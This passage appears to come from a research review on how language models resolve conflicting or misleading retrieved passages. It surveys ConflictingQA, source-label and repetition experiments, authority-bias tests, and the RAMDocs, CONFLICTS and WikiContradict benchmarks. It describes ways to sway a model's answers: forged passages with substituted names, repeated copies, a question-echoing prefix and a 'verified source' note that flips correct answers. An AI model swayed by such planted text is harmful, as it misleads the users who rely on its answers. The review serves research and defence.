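The texts are closer to retrieved passages. Some were made by putting a wrong name into true statements about the right answer, much like entity substitution. Others are true but irrelevant statements about the wrong answer. The main results do not separate these two kinds. The table shows accuracy in per cent after one misleading text, with no true passage beside it. "Reasoning first" means the model was prompted to reason before it answered.

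| Model | Low score | High score | Low score, reasoning first | High score, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.2 | 87.2 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.2 | 85.4 | 59.3 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 77.8 | 87.1 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | 80.3 | 88.2 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

All the models had scored 99% or more on these questions without the text, and adding one text lowered their scores by 12 to 25 points. Every model did 8 to 10 points better on the high-scoring facts than on the others. Related knowledge may protect these facts, as Xu and colleagues propose. But the high-scoring questions were also easier and more popular, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10 against 4. Popularity was correlated with resistance in GPT-4 too, and it is hard to say what the related questions add without comparing equally popular facts.

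Reasoning did not reliably help. Prompting Qwen3 to reason first lowered its accuracy by 16 points on the low-scoring questions and 19 on the high-scoring ones. Qwen3 Thinking, a version trained to reason at length before it answers, was about two points more accurate than ordinary Qwen3. That advantage is uncertain because the accuracy figures exclude refusals, the Thinking model refused more often on low-scoring questions, and each model had its own set of questions. Asking the model to reconsider after its first answer worked better. It brought Qwen3's accuracy to 84.1% on low-scoring questions and 90.2% on high-scoring ones, though it slightly lowered Qwen2.5's scores.

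The paper's most striking figure, a fall from 100% to 33.8%, comes from a pilot in which Qwen3 read a unanimous wrong answer from other agents rather than passages. In the main experiment, Qwen3 still scored about 62% and 81% on the two groups of questions when every agent was wrong.

These scores give only indirect evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The figures from RGB, ClashEval, FaithEval and Xie and colleagues come from models released by 2024, and Xu and colleagues tested open models of moderate size. *Thomson* (2026), a model report from August, includes FaithEval but leaves out its counterfactual task, so it offers no comparable score. In the somewhat newer tests of the MIRAGE defence, GPT-5-mini without the defence did far worse when given only false passages than when given none, so its greater knowledge was not enough to protect it from false text.

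### Training a model to give the same answer whatever it reads

Xu and colleagues also tried to make newly learned facts more resistant to misleading text. They taught Qwen2.5 a set of 100 facts it had previously got wrong, using many rewordings of each question and answer. It then answered 92.4% of the questions correctly, but only 41.6% after reading a misleading text. Evidently, a model can learn a fact well by the usual measure and still often abandon it when a passage contradicts it.

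Their alternative keeps a frozen copy of this model as a teacher. The student model sees the same question x with some text c in front of it, either related to the fact or taken from ordinary web pages, and training minimises

L = average over c of KL( P_T(y | x) ‖ P_S(y | c, x) )

where P_T and P_S are the probabilities that teacher and student give to an answer y, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities depart from the teacher's. The loss is lowest when the added text makes no difference. Accuracy after a misleading text rose to 63.0%, and accuracy without one was 93.0%.

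FiD, trained on clean passages, is not taught to reject false ones, but this loss has the opposite flaw because it does not reward a model for using what it reads. If the teacher has learned that Lunn designed the viaduct, the student learns to keep that answer even when given the Hale passage. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make errors harder to correct, but their stress tests contain only misleading material. They would need to test true passages that contradict a mistaken memory, as ClashEval does, to find out how much of the gain comes from better judgement and how much from ignoring the passage.

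## Which passage a model believes: the ConflictingQA and source-label experiments

A model cannot always use its memory to settle a conflict between passages, because it may have no stored answer or the question may be one on which informed people differ. Its answer then depends on the passages and on any labels that show their source. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studied the wording of real web pages. Later experiments kept the wording fixed and changed only the source label.

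### Contested questions and win rates

Wan and colleagues' dataset, ConflictingQA, consists of yes-or-no questions written by GPT-4, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers turned each question into an affirmative and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and kept the most relevant 512 tokens of each page. Two language models labelled each excerpt as supporting "yes" or "no", and the researchers dropped any that the two labelled differently. They added no web addresses or dates to the excerpts, so the models being tested had little besides the text to judge by.

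The tested model reads one paragraph from each side and must answer "Yes" or "No" using only what it has read. A paragraph's *win rate* is the share of these contests in which the model gives that paragraph's answer. For a paragraph p that supports "yes",

WR(p, q) = (1/|N|) Σ_{n ∈ N} 1[f(p, n, q) = yes]

where N is the set of opposing paragraphs, f(p, n, q) is the model's answer to question q after reading p and n, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not.

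Suppose the question is whether the Orrin Viaduct can carry heavy freight trains, and an engineer's blog that supports "yes" is paired with each of five paragraphs that support "no". Each pair appears in both orders, giving ten comparisons. If the model answers "Yes" four times when the blog comes first and three times when it comes second, the blog's win rate is 70%.

That figure could reflect a persuasive blog, weak opponents, or a model that tends to answer "Yes" whatever it reads. To reduce the last problem, Wan and colleagues balanced the data they used to compare features, so that each answer to a question had equal numbers of convincing and unconvincing paragraphs. They also dropped any paragraph whose answer the model did not give even when no other paragraph contradicted it. This filter limits the influence of the model's memory, but it also excludes paragraphs a model would reject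 outright.

For Llama 2 Chat, the search produced 2,208 paragraphs on 238 questions, and 912 of those paragraphs had the required five or more opponents. Because none of the questions has a reference answer, a paragraph's win rate measures how much it influences the model, and a false paragraph can have a high win rate.

### Relevance and style

Wan and colleagues compared the win rates with six automatic measures of the text, for GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models. Readability and the number of different words did not predict winning. Sentiment and perplexity (how improbable a small language model finds the text) had slight effects that varied between models. Relevance, measured as the similarity between the vectors for the question and the paragraph, was the best predictor and correlated strongly with the win rate for every model except GPT-4. The length of the longest run of words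 that the paragraph shared with the question was a weaker predictor.

The exception for GPT-4 is based on only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 judged differently. The paper does not explain the small number. GPT-4 may have usually given the same answer to a question whichever paragraphs it saw, which would have left few paragraphs after the balancing.

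Relying on relevance is partly sensible, because a paragraph about freight trains on the viaduct is better evidence on that question than a general history of the bridge. To test whether relevance mattered apart from the evidence, the experimenters edited the paragraphs that supported "yes" and measured the change in win rate. They compared it with the change from a control edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

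Edits meant to increase relevance raised the win rate substantially. One of them only put "The following text is about the question:" and the question in front of the paragraph. This addition gives no evidence for either answer. Restatements worded like the question had similarly misled FiD and GPT-3.5.

Other relevance edits changed more than relevance. One added a sentence that made the answer obvious, such as a statement that producing a bottle of water uses more water than the bottle holds. It is reasonable for a model told to answer from the text to be swayed by an explicit answer. Another edit stuffed the paragraph with keywords, but the paragraph and the question then shared a run of only 2.47 words on average, about the same as after an edit that added background information (2.46). The question prefix raised that figure to 6.89.

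The edits to style had a neutral or negative effect. They included adding scientific references or an author's contact details, and making the text sound more confident, technical or objective. Wan and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore features that people find important for judging credibility.

Some of these edits may also have weakened the argument. In one example, the original text calls a landline "probably more secure than a cell phone" and urges readers to use one to verify strange requests. The "objective" version says that landlines "may offer more secure communication" and omits the advice. A lower win rate after such an edit could be due to the weaker claim. Claude Instant added the scientific references, presumably without looking any up, so a model that ignored them would not be making a mistake.

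The comparison with people is indirect too, because it relies on earlier studies of how people judge websites, not on tests with these pairs of paragraphs. The experimenters edited only one side, so an edit that made a model more likely to answer "Yes" in general would look as if it had made the paragraph more convincing.

### Choices and stated ratings

Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate the credibility of each paragraph from one to five, and gave them two human-rated paragraphs as examples. The ratings had little correlation with the win rates. A developer who filtered passages by asking the model which were credible could therefore remove many that had little influence on the answer and keep some that decided it.

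This does not prove that the models misreport their own judgements, because the two tasks differ. The model rated each paragraph alone, without the question, and the prompt asked about the credibility of the source. A careful account of the viaduct's stonework might deserve a five and still lose to every opposing paragraph when the question is about freight trains.

Stated and actual preferences agreed better in a later experiment that compared sources directly. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) asked models which of two sources was more credible, then observed which source's claim they chose. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model favored the same source both times, but significantly more strongly when asked about credibility. In 38, it significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when choosing a claim.

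### The same fact under different labels

Web pages from different sources also differ in wording, relevance and content. Schuster and colleagues removed those differences by showing models pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations. Both tables in a pair described the same entity but differed in one value. In one pair, a business owner called Sarah Kim was born in October 1986 in one table and August 1987 in the other. The researchers made 7,440 pairs and checked that models chose the original and altered values about equally often when the tables had no labels.

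They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights". A model's *source preference* is the change that the labels make to the probability of an answer:

SP = P(A | tables with labels) − P(A | tables without labels)

A model might give the 1986 date a probability of 0.50 without labels, and 0.65 when the registry supports that date and a social media user supports the other. Its preference for the registry is then 15 percentage points. The experimenters averaged this preference over all pairs, with the tables in both orders.

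The source-label experiments tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All of them preferred a value with a source to one marked "No source available". The overall ranking across models put government first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

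Every model also tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues presented the circulation figures as article numbers instead, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just choosing the larger number. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

Without source labels, the models had no grounds for choosing either date, but when offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, nine of the thirteen gave it an average probability of 20% or less. Most models still favored institutions when this option was available.

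Real outlets' names have similar effects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had language models choose among three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably shifted the models' choices. Most of the larger models favoured the names of left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those names were attached to articles from right-leaning outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce this preference and sometimes increased it.

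### What a label can justify

A model can choose a claim because its source label is reputable without judging whether the claim is true. The tables about Sarah Kim contain no evidence for either birth date, so a model that chooses the registry's date has judged only the source, though that can still be a reasonable choice.

Suppose an archive is right about 95% of the bridge designers it names, and a social media user about 70%. Each picks at random from ten wrong names when mistaken, and Hale and Lunn are equally likely before anyone reads anything. If the archive names Hale and the user names Lunn, Bayes' rule gives

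P(Hale) = (0.95 × 0.03) / (0.95 × 0.03 + 0.005 × 0.70) ≈ 0.89

where 0.03 is the chance that the user names Lunn by mistake, and 0.005 is the chance that the archive names Hale by mistake. A reader who knows nothing else about the bridge should answer "Hale", but should also expect to be wrong about one time in nine.

The inference requires the source to have a record of accuracy on the kind of fact in question. A civil registry, for example, is a good authority on birth dates but a poor one on artificial sweeteners. Models adjust to the subject to some extent. When Khan and colleagues had them recommend papers for a seminar, a model chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but 19% of the time when they were about computer vision.

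The label must also be genuine. Khan and colleagues found that models usually recognised an outlet by its web address or social media handle if it resembled the outlet's name, and they warn that impersonators could exploit this. Recognition sometimes failed, however. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck.

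Schuster and colleagues' invented sources have no record of accuracy, so nobody can score the models' ranking of them as right or wrong. A test of whether models use labels well would need sources with known error rates, including some reputable ones that are wrong.

### A second copy outweighs a better source

An archive can also be outvoted. If two users independently name Lunn, the calculation becomes

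P(Hale) = (0.95 × 0.03²) / (0.95 × 0.03² + 0.005 × 0.70²) ≈ 0.26

and the reader should switch to Lunn, because two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong name. (If Hale and Lunn were the only possible designers, such a coincidence would be much likelier, and Hale would stay ahead at 78%.) If the same user posts the claim twice, nothing has changed and the answer should still be Hale.

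Schuster and colleagues tested these cases by giving the models one government table and a conflicting value supported by social media users. The results table shows how much each arrangement changed the models' preference compared with having one table on each side, averaged over all 13 models.

| Support for the users' value | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
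| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

Repeating the table made every model prefer the value from social media, even when both copies came from one user. Naming a second user without repeating the table had a much smaller effect, and the models still preferred the government's value. They responded mainly to the amount of text and hardly to the number of sources, which is nearly the opposite of what they should do according to the calculation. A single table with two names in its heading might suggest a joint report rather than two independent ones, which would partly justify the models' caution about the second name, but not the 30-point shift for a repeated post.

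In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, models accepted more false claims after reading copied news reports, but each copy carried a different outlet's name, which could have made the copies look like independent reports. Here repetition worked even without different outlet names. People have a similar weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate when they have seen it before.

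An instruction to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the extra copy. As in Xu and colleagues' method for protecting facts against misleading text, a frozen copy of the model serves as the teacher:

L = 0.2 · KL(T(C) ‖ S(C)) + 0.8 · KL(T(C) ‖ S(C⁺))

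C is a prompt with one table on each side, and C⁺ is the same prompt with one table repeated. T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the two answers, and KL is again the gap between them. The first term keeps the student close to its original preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table is repeated.

The training used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users. When a government source opposed a table with no source, the training and an instruction to consider credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so it kept 72.5% of the original preference. When the government source opposed a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the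 preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

As the 3.4 figure shows, this small model barely distinguished a government agency from a social media user before training. One extra copy of a passage had about ten times the effect.

The method works on exact copies, which software could delete. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that real collections are harder to clean and that deletion should take account of who published each copy. They have not established that the training works on reworded copies, which are the ones that software misses. Training also made the model respond more similarly to two tables from different users and one table naming both users. This is an improvement if the users copied each other, but a model that treats any second report as a repetition will ignore real corroboration.

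### Wrong answers with a good label

In these tests, models could use only the labels and the number of copies to choose an answer. A reputable label does more harm when it leads a model to change an answer that was already correct.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions that read "According to the verified source, the answer is" and then gave a wrong answer. The note offered no evidence, and no passage contradicted it. In seven of the eight models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, it changed 45–88% of previously correct answers to the wrong one in the note. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers, so newer models need not have this weakness.

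Every version of the label named the same wrong answer, but the wording affected how often models accepted it. Each of the five open models accepted it least often when it was worded as a hedged suggestion and most often when it was attributed to a "verified source". Most of the eight models accepted the answer less often from a user who claimed to be an expert than from the verified source. Training a model not to agree with its users may therefore leave it just as likely to agree with a document.

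*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) reports the same pattern for 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions. The models accepted a wrong answer more often, and became more confident in it, when the person endorsing it had more expertise.

Prestige does not always matter, though. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and fabricated citations to true and false claims and tested seven models. Both kinds of citation made the models hallucinate more often, but the prestige of the cited journal or conference made a negligible difference. The models may respond to the presence of a citation, whatever its source. In ConflictingQA, scientific references did not make models more likely to favor a paragraph, but there the references were a small part of a long text, which was presented with an opposing one.

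A label can also change a model's confidence without making its answers more accurate. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science questions with passages that all contained the right answer. Some passages cited an authoritative source, others an anonymous post or a private individual. When the models had to state their confidence, it was higher with the authoritative source, but their accuracy was lower. But when the researchers sampled several answers to each question instead, accuracy was mostly higher with the authoritative source.

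Kim, Kim and Thorne also tested passages that contradicted themselves. GPT-4o answered 73% of the 200 science questions correctly without a passage, 91.5% with a correct passage and 67.5% with a passage whose sentences had all been replaced by conflicting ones. When they kept the correct passage and added half as many sentences contradicting it, accuracy was 90.5%, and the model's stated confidence fell only from 98.6% to 97.7%. The added sentences may have denied the right answer without offering another, leaving the model with one candidate to copy. FiD similarly often copied names from negated sentences.

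They suggest that pretraining text is mostly correct and well justified, so models get little practice with unreliable evidence. This resembles the argument about FiD's training on clean passages, but they offer it as speculation and did not vary the training data.

Kumar and Chopra intervened inside the models instead. They averaged the difference between a model's internal vectors with and without an endorsement, which gives a direction v of length 1. They then removed that direction from each vector h as the model processed a question:

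h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along v. For Qwen3.5, this reduced agreement with the wrong source on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%. The reductions were smaller for GPT-OSS (59.9% to 44.0%) and two OLMo models, and Gemma 4 hardly changed. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models could still learn from a correct source, so the intervention may have made them less responsive to sources in general.

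A retrieval system could avoid part of the problem without changing the model. Anyone can write "verified" in the text of a web page, but the system has the address it fetched the page from. It could supply that address as the label and tell the model to disregard claims of authority in the text. But instructions failed in the experiments on repetition and news outlets, which suggests that the model would not always follow this one.

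## Telling error from legitimate disagreement: the RAMDocs and CONFLICTS benchmarks

A reliable source label helps a model choose between two passages, but on some questions the model should not choose. If one passage says Thomas Hale designed the Orrin Viaduct and another says Peter Lunn did, one passage may be false, but it is also possible that two viaducts share the name, that Lunn designed a replacement, or that historians disagree. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sort such cases into five categories and expect a different response to each.

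| Category | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One passage has "Hale", another "Thomas Hale" | Answer directly, without hedging |
| Complementary information | Two viaducts share the name | Give both answers, without presenting them as a dispute |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Historians disagree about whose design the builders used | Summarise the views neutrally |
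| Outdated information | The Hale passage is older than Lunn's replacement bridge | Give the newer answer, with or without a mention of the older one |
| Misinformation | A forger has put Lunn's name in a passage about Hale's bridge | Disregard the false passage |

Answers are complementary if one person could accept all of them at once.

No single rule produces all five responses. A model that always picks one answer leaves out a real viaduct when there are two, and a model that always gives both repeats the forger's claim. Chen and colleagues trained their calibrator to abstain, which withholds an answer even where a good one exists. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) similarly criticizes existing methods for handling conflicts between a passage and the model's memory, because they decide which should prevail before they see the question. The size of the disagreement is no guide either, since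 on that paper's benchmark it was the same whether the model was right or wrong.

### Namesakes, false names and irrelevant pages

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, April 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a benchmark that combines several kinds of conflict in the same question. Its 500 questions come from AmbigDocs, an earlier dataset about different people, places and things that share a name. One asks what year Michael Jordan was born. A passage on the basketball player gives 1963, a passage on a Berkeley professor gives 1956, and both are right. An altered passage gives 1998 for the basketball player, and another passage about him gives no birth year.

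Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. Wang and colleagues added zero to two documents with a false answer and zero to two irrelevant ones. The average question has 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer, 0.6 support a false one and 1.1 support neither. An output is correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs on RAMDocs.

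| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| All documents in one prompt | 32.6 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| Astute RAG | 31.8 | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| MADAM-RAG | 34.4 | 26.4 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG, an earlier defence, has the model write passages from memory, group them with the retrieved ones by agreement, and answer from the group that seems most reliable. MADAM-RAG, Wang and colleagues' own method, beats the single prompt by 1.8 points for Llama, or nine questions, and by 5.8 points for Qwen. The GPT-4o-mini scores must come from a smaller sample, because 2.5% of 500 would be 12.5 questions. All of them are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200.

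Astute RAG's results on two other datasets show that a fixed rule can fail when a question needs several answers. On contradictory documents from FaithEval, where Wang and colleagues accept only one answer, Astute RAG beat the single prompt with all three models. On AmbigDocs, where a correct output needs several answers, it did worse with all three, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 51.5 to 15.0.

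Failure to reject false documents can explain only part of the low scores on RAMDocs. With an average of 0.61 false documents per question, at least 39% of the questions have none. A model that listed every answer in its documents would get all of those questions right and beat every system in the table. The models tested must often have left out a valid answer, or worded one in a way the scoring did not recognise.

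### A debate with one agent per document

MADAM-RAG separates the reading of the documents from the comparison of their answers.

1. The system assigns each document d_i to its own agent. All the agents are the same language model, L, but each one receives only the question q and its own document, and produces an answer with an explanation, r_i = L(q, d_i).
2. An *aggregator*, a model with a different prompt, receives the agents' responses but not the documents. It writes a combined answer y and an explanation e.
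3. In the next round, each agent reads its document again along with the aggregator's output, and may revise its answer: r_i^(t) = L(q, d_i, y^(t−1), e^(t−1)).
4. The debate stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. The aggregator's last answer is the output.

Three rounds on an average RAMDocs question take about 20 model calls, while the single prompt takes one. The extra calls allow an answer with little support to be considered. The agent with the page on the professor will answer "1956" in the first round, no matter how many pages are about the basketball player.

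But the debate adds no evidence. If the Hale agent and the Lunn agent describe the same viaduct, the aggregator can use only their explanations and its own memory. The solved example in its prompt helps little, because it rejects 1998 on the grounds that another agent gave 1963, and the same reasoning would justify rejecting 1963. One response does contain a good reason to reject 1998, which is that Jordan won a college championship in 1982, but the example dismisses that response as useless.

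Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method with Llama on FaithEval. When they joined the agents' answers together without an aggregator, accuracy was about 3% after one round and 24% after three. (The paper lists the first figure as 30%, but the gains it reports elsewhere imply 3%.) With the aggregator, accuracy was 37.8% after one round and 43.1% after three. The single prompt scored 27.3%. Separate reading and one pass of the aggregator therefore accounted for 10.5 of the 15.8 points that MADAM-RAG gained over the single prompt, and the later rounds accounted for 5.3. On RAMDocs, two more rounds raised precision only from 67.4% to 68.6%, and recall fell slightly.

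A successor, *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), also gives each document to its own agent but uses fixed rules to group the answers. Its strict score on Chinese and English documents that contradict each other was 96.7% in June 2026. This score is not comparable with the scores on RAMDocs, which has a different mixture of conflicts.

### Why counting documents fails

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of documents supporting each answer, in two experiments with 200 questions each. In one, every document was genuine and each question had two valid answers, one supported by a single document and the other by one to three. As the support became less even, the single prompt's score fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to leave out the answer with fewer documents. MADAM-RAG's score fell less.

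In the other experiment, each of the two valid answers had one supporting document, and the experimenters added up to three documents supporting a false answer. The scores of the single prompt and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG scored highest at each level of misinformation, but its accuracy also fell.

In both experiments, three documents can support one answer while a single document supports another. Majority voting wrongly picks only the answer with three documents, when the model should keep both answers if all the documents are genuine and drop the answer with three if those three are forgeries.

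A more useful question is whether the documents describe the same thing. The years 1963 and 1956 belong to two different men, so both can be correct, but 1963 and 1998 are conflicting claims about one man. Separating these cases identifies the answers a model must choose between, but it doesn't provide a reason to prefer one of them.

Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, found that agents in a debate benefit from seeing rival claims. Their agents look up facts in a shared memory, which in the usual design returns only the winner among conflicting facts. When the memory instead returned a ranked list of the conflicting facts, F1 rose by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122. A check on how well each claim fitted the existing memory backfired. The false claims always used names already in the memory, while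 only 53% of the correct answers did, so the check could favour a false claim over a correct answer whose name was not yet there.

### Real search results sorted by hand

RAMDocs contains no outdated passages or contested questions. Cattan and colleagues cover both in CONFLICTS, a June 2025 benchmark that uses real search results. They took 458 questions from existing datasets, including SituatedQA and ConflictingQA, collected an average of 9.2 Google results for each, and kept the most relevant 512 tokens of each page. Google's short snippets would not have been enough. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", they gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these dates referred to different events in the company's history.

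Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently assigned each question to a category and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the question from each page separately, and the annotators could use its answers as hints so that they didn't have to read every page in full. The annotators found no conflict in 161 questions, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or research in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5. Cattan and colleagues describe 65% of the questions as conflicting, but the figure falls to 40% without the complementary cases, in which the answers are compatible by definition.

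Models were only moderately good at naming the category of conflict. When given the category definitions and examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 65.3% of the time, GPT-4o 59.2% and Qwen2.5 72B 53.1%. Answering "no conflict" every time would score 35%.

Cattan and colleagues then had models answer the questions, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each response followed the expected behaviour for its category. These judgements matched people's on 89 of 100 sampled responses. The table gives the percentage of suitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode.

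| Category | Plain prompt | Model names the category first | Model is told the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

The average score across all categories and six model versions was 64.5% with the plain prompt, 73.5% when the model named the category first, and 88.7% when the prompt supplied the category. The average was 71.2% when the model named the category and answered in a single step.

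For the model in the table, naming the category helped only on contested questions, where it usually presented only one view or leaned heavily towards one when given the plain prompt. On the other questions, naming the category changed little or made the answers slightly worse.

Most of the unsuitable responses were factually correct but hedged when the sources agreed, or presented an old figure and a new one as a dispute. One response, for example, gave 258 and "over 260" as rival counts of visitors to the International Space Station, when one source was simply older. On questions with a single correct answer, the models included that answer 87–92% of the time with the plain prompt, and giving them the category made little difference.

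The category indicates what form the answer should take, but not which passages are reliable. This may be why it helped least with outdated and false passages, where the model still has to choose the right one. The 24-point gain is therefore mostly in how answers are presented. In ordinary use, nobody is there to give the system the category.

### The cost of a wrong category

A model that names the category itself will sometimes apply the wrong rule. If it is right with probability a, and gives suitable responses at a rate R after a correct category and W after a wrong one, then

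overall score = a·R + (1 − a)·W

Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking named the right category 65.3% of the time (a = 0.653), scored about 88% when told the category (R), and scored 75.1% overall. These figures imply a score of about 51% when it named the wrong category (W), well below its 65.7% with the plain prompt. A wrong category seems to be worse than none, and naming the category helps only if the model is right more than about 40% of the time. This estimate assumes that questions with easily recognised categories are otherwise no easier to answer.

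*ConflictRAG* (May 2026) describes a system that detects the type of conflict and applies a strategy designed for it. The paper reports gains of 5.3 to 6.1 points on three datasets. Some of that gain came from the formatting of the answers, since the language model judging them gave lower scores without the system's annotations. A cautious estimate of the remaining gain is 3.1 to 3.7 points. In the same tests, Self-RAG, which filters the passages it retrieves, scored slightly below ordinary retrieval, probably because it discarded passages that contradicted each other.

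Training can also teach a model the categories. *From Evidence to Judgment*, first posted in December 2025, uses 943 examples, some from CONFLICTS. The model learns to write a verdict on each document, name one of the five categories and then answer or refuse. The experiments cover four models, each with a long and a short prompt. On average, the share of responses that suited the category rose from 74% to 79%, a much smaller improvement than in refusals.

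Telling these trained models the true category added only 1.3 points, compared with 24 in CONFLICTS. They had already learned which response goes with which category, which probably explains the smaller gain. Telling the untrained models the category lowered the share of claims with proper support and citations by about 24 points.

All these scores depend on a judgement that people also find difficult. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, human reviewers judged whether responses suited their categories and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The language models that did the scoring agreed with the reviewers at only 0.41.

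### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Some contradictions are errors that a reader cannot resolve. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) started from passages that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as inconsistent. Only 130 of the 261 flags they checked were valid, and from these they made 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages. In one pair, the number of monks who know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse is three in one passage and two in the other. In 36% of cases, a reader has to do some reasoning to see the contradiction, such as subtracting 1,195 from 1,959 to find the number of survivors of the *Lusitania* from one passage.

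A response counted as correct only if it gave both answers, made clear that the passages disagreed and did not favour either. People judged the responses of five models to 48 of the questions, with these results in June 2024:

- GPT-4 gave a correct response 6.3% of the time, or three times in 48. An instruction to consider conflicting information raised this to 10.4%.
- Llama 3 70B rose from 10.4% to 43.8% with the same instruction. Most of the gain was on contradictions that needed no reasoning.

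When asked only to detect contradictions, GPT-4 found and reasonably explained about 88% of them. But when the experimenters removed the contradiction from pairs of passages, it correctly called only 44% of the pairs consistent and reported nonexistent conflicts in the rest. Its high detection rate therefore partly reflects a tendency to report contradictions when asked to look for them. GPT-4 is more than two years old, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

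The monastery has either two or three monks at any one time, so at least one passage is wrong or out of date. Under the CONFLICTS rules, a model should give the correct number. Hou and colleagues ask for both numbers because the passages come from the same encyclopedia and there is no reason to prefer either. The right response therefore depends on both how the conflict arose and what the model can find out. A model with access to the monastery's own website should look up the number and give it.

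Researchers have scored FaithEval's contradictory documents by different rules. A model that replied "the documents disagree" would pass FaithEval's own test but fail Wang and colleagues' version, which accepts only the true answer.

### Constructed and natural conflicts

Experimenters who construct a conflict know which passage is false and can change one thing at a time. This control let Wang and colleagues add a third forged document and measure its effect. But the results depend heavily on how the conflict is constructed. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests with contradictions between text and a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. In April 2026, Qwen3-8B's exact-match score fell from 76.3 to 52.4 in one version of the test and to 7.6 in another.

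Constructed errors, such as randomly substituted names, also lack the traceable causes that real errors can have. One of the five cases of misinformation in CONFLICTS is a page that gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. Another search result shows that the season ran from 4 April to 30 May, so a careful reader can see how the mistake arose.

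Natural conflicts are common enough to matter. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites one study in which 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google returned conflicting evidence, and another in which more than half of ordinary open-domain questions were ambiguous. CONFLICTS cannot be used to confirm these rates because Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely to produce disagreement.

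CONFLICTS also contains only five cases of misinformation, too few to measure how well a model rejects falsehoods. Cattan and colleagues think false pages are rare because search engines rank unreliable sites lower. That is somewhat reassuring for everyday searches, but not for cases where a forger has learned how to rank highly, or for collections that no search company filters.

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) includes questions on which a newer internal company document overrides an older one. If the retriever returns only the older document, even a model that handles outdated passages correctly when given both versions will report outdated information as fact, because its input contains no conflict.

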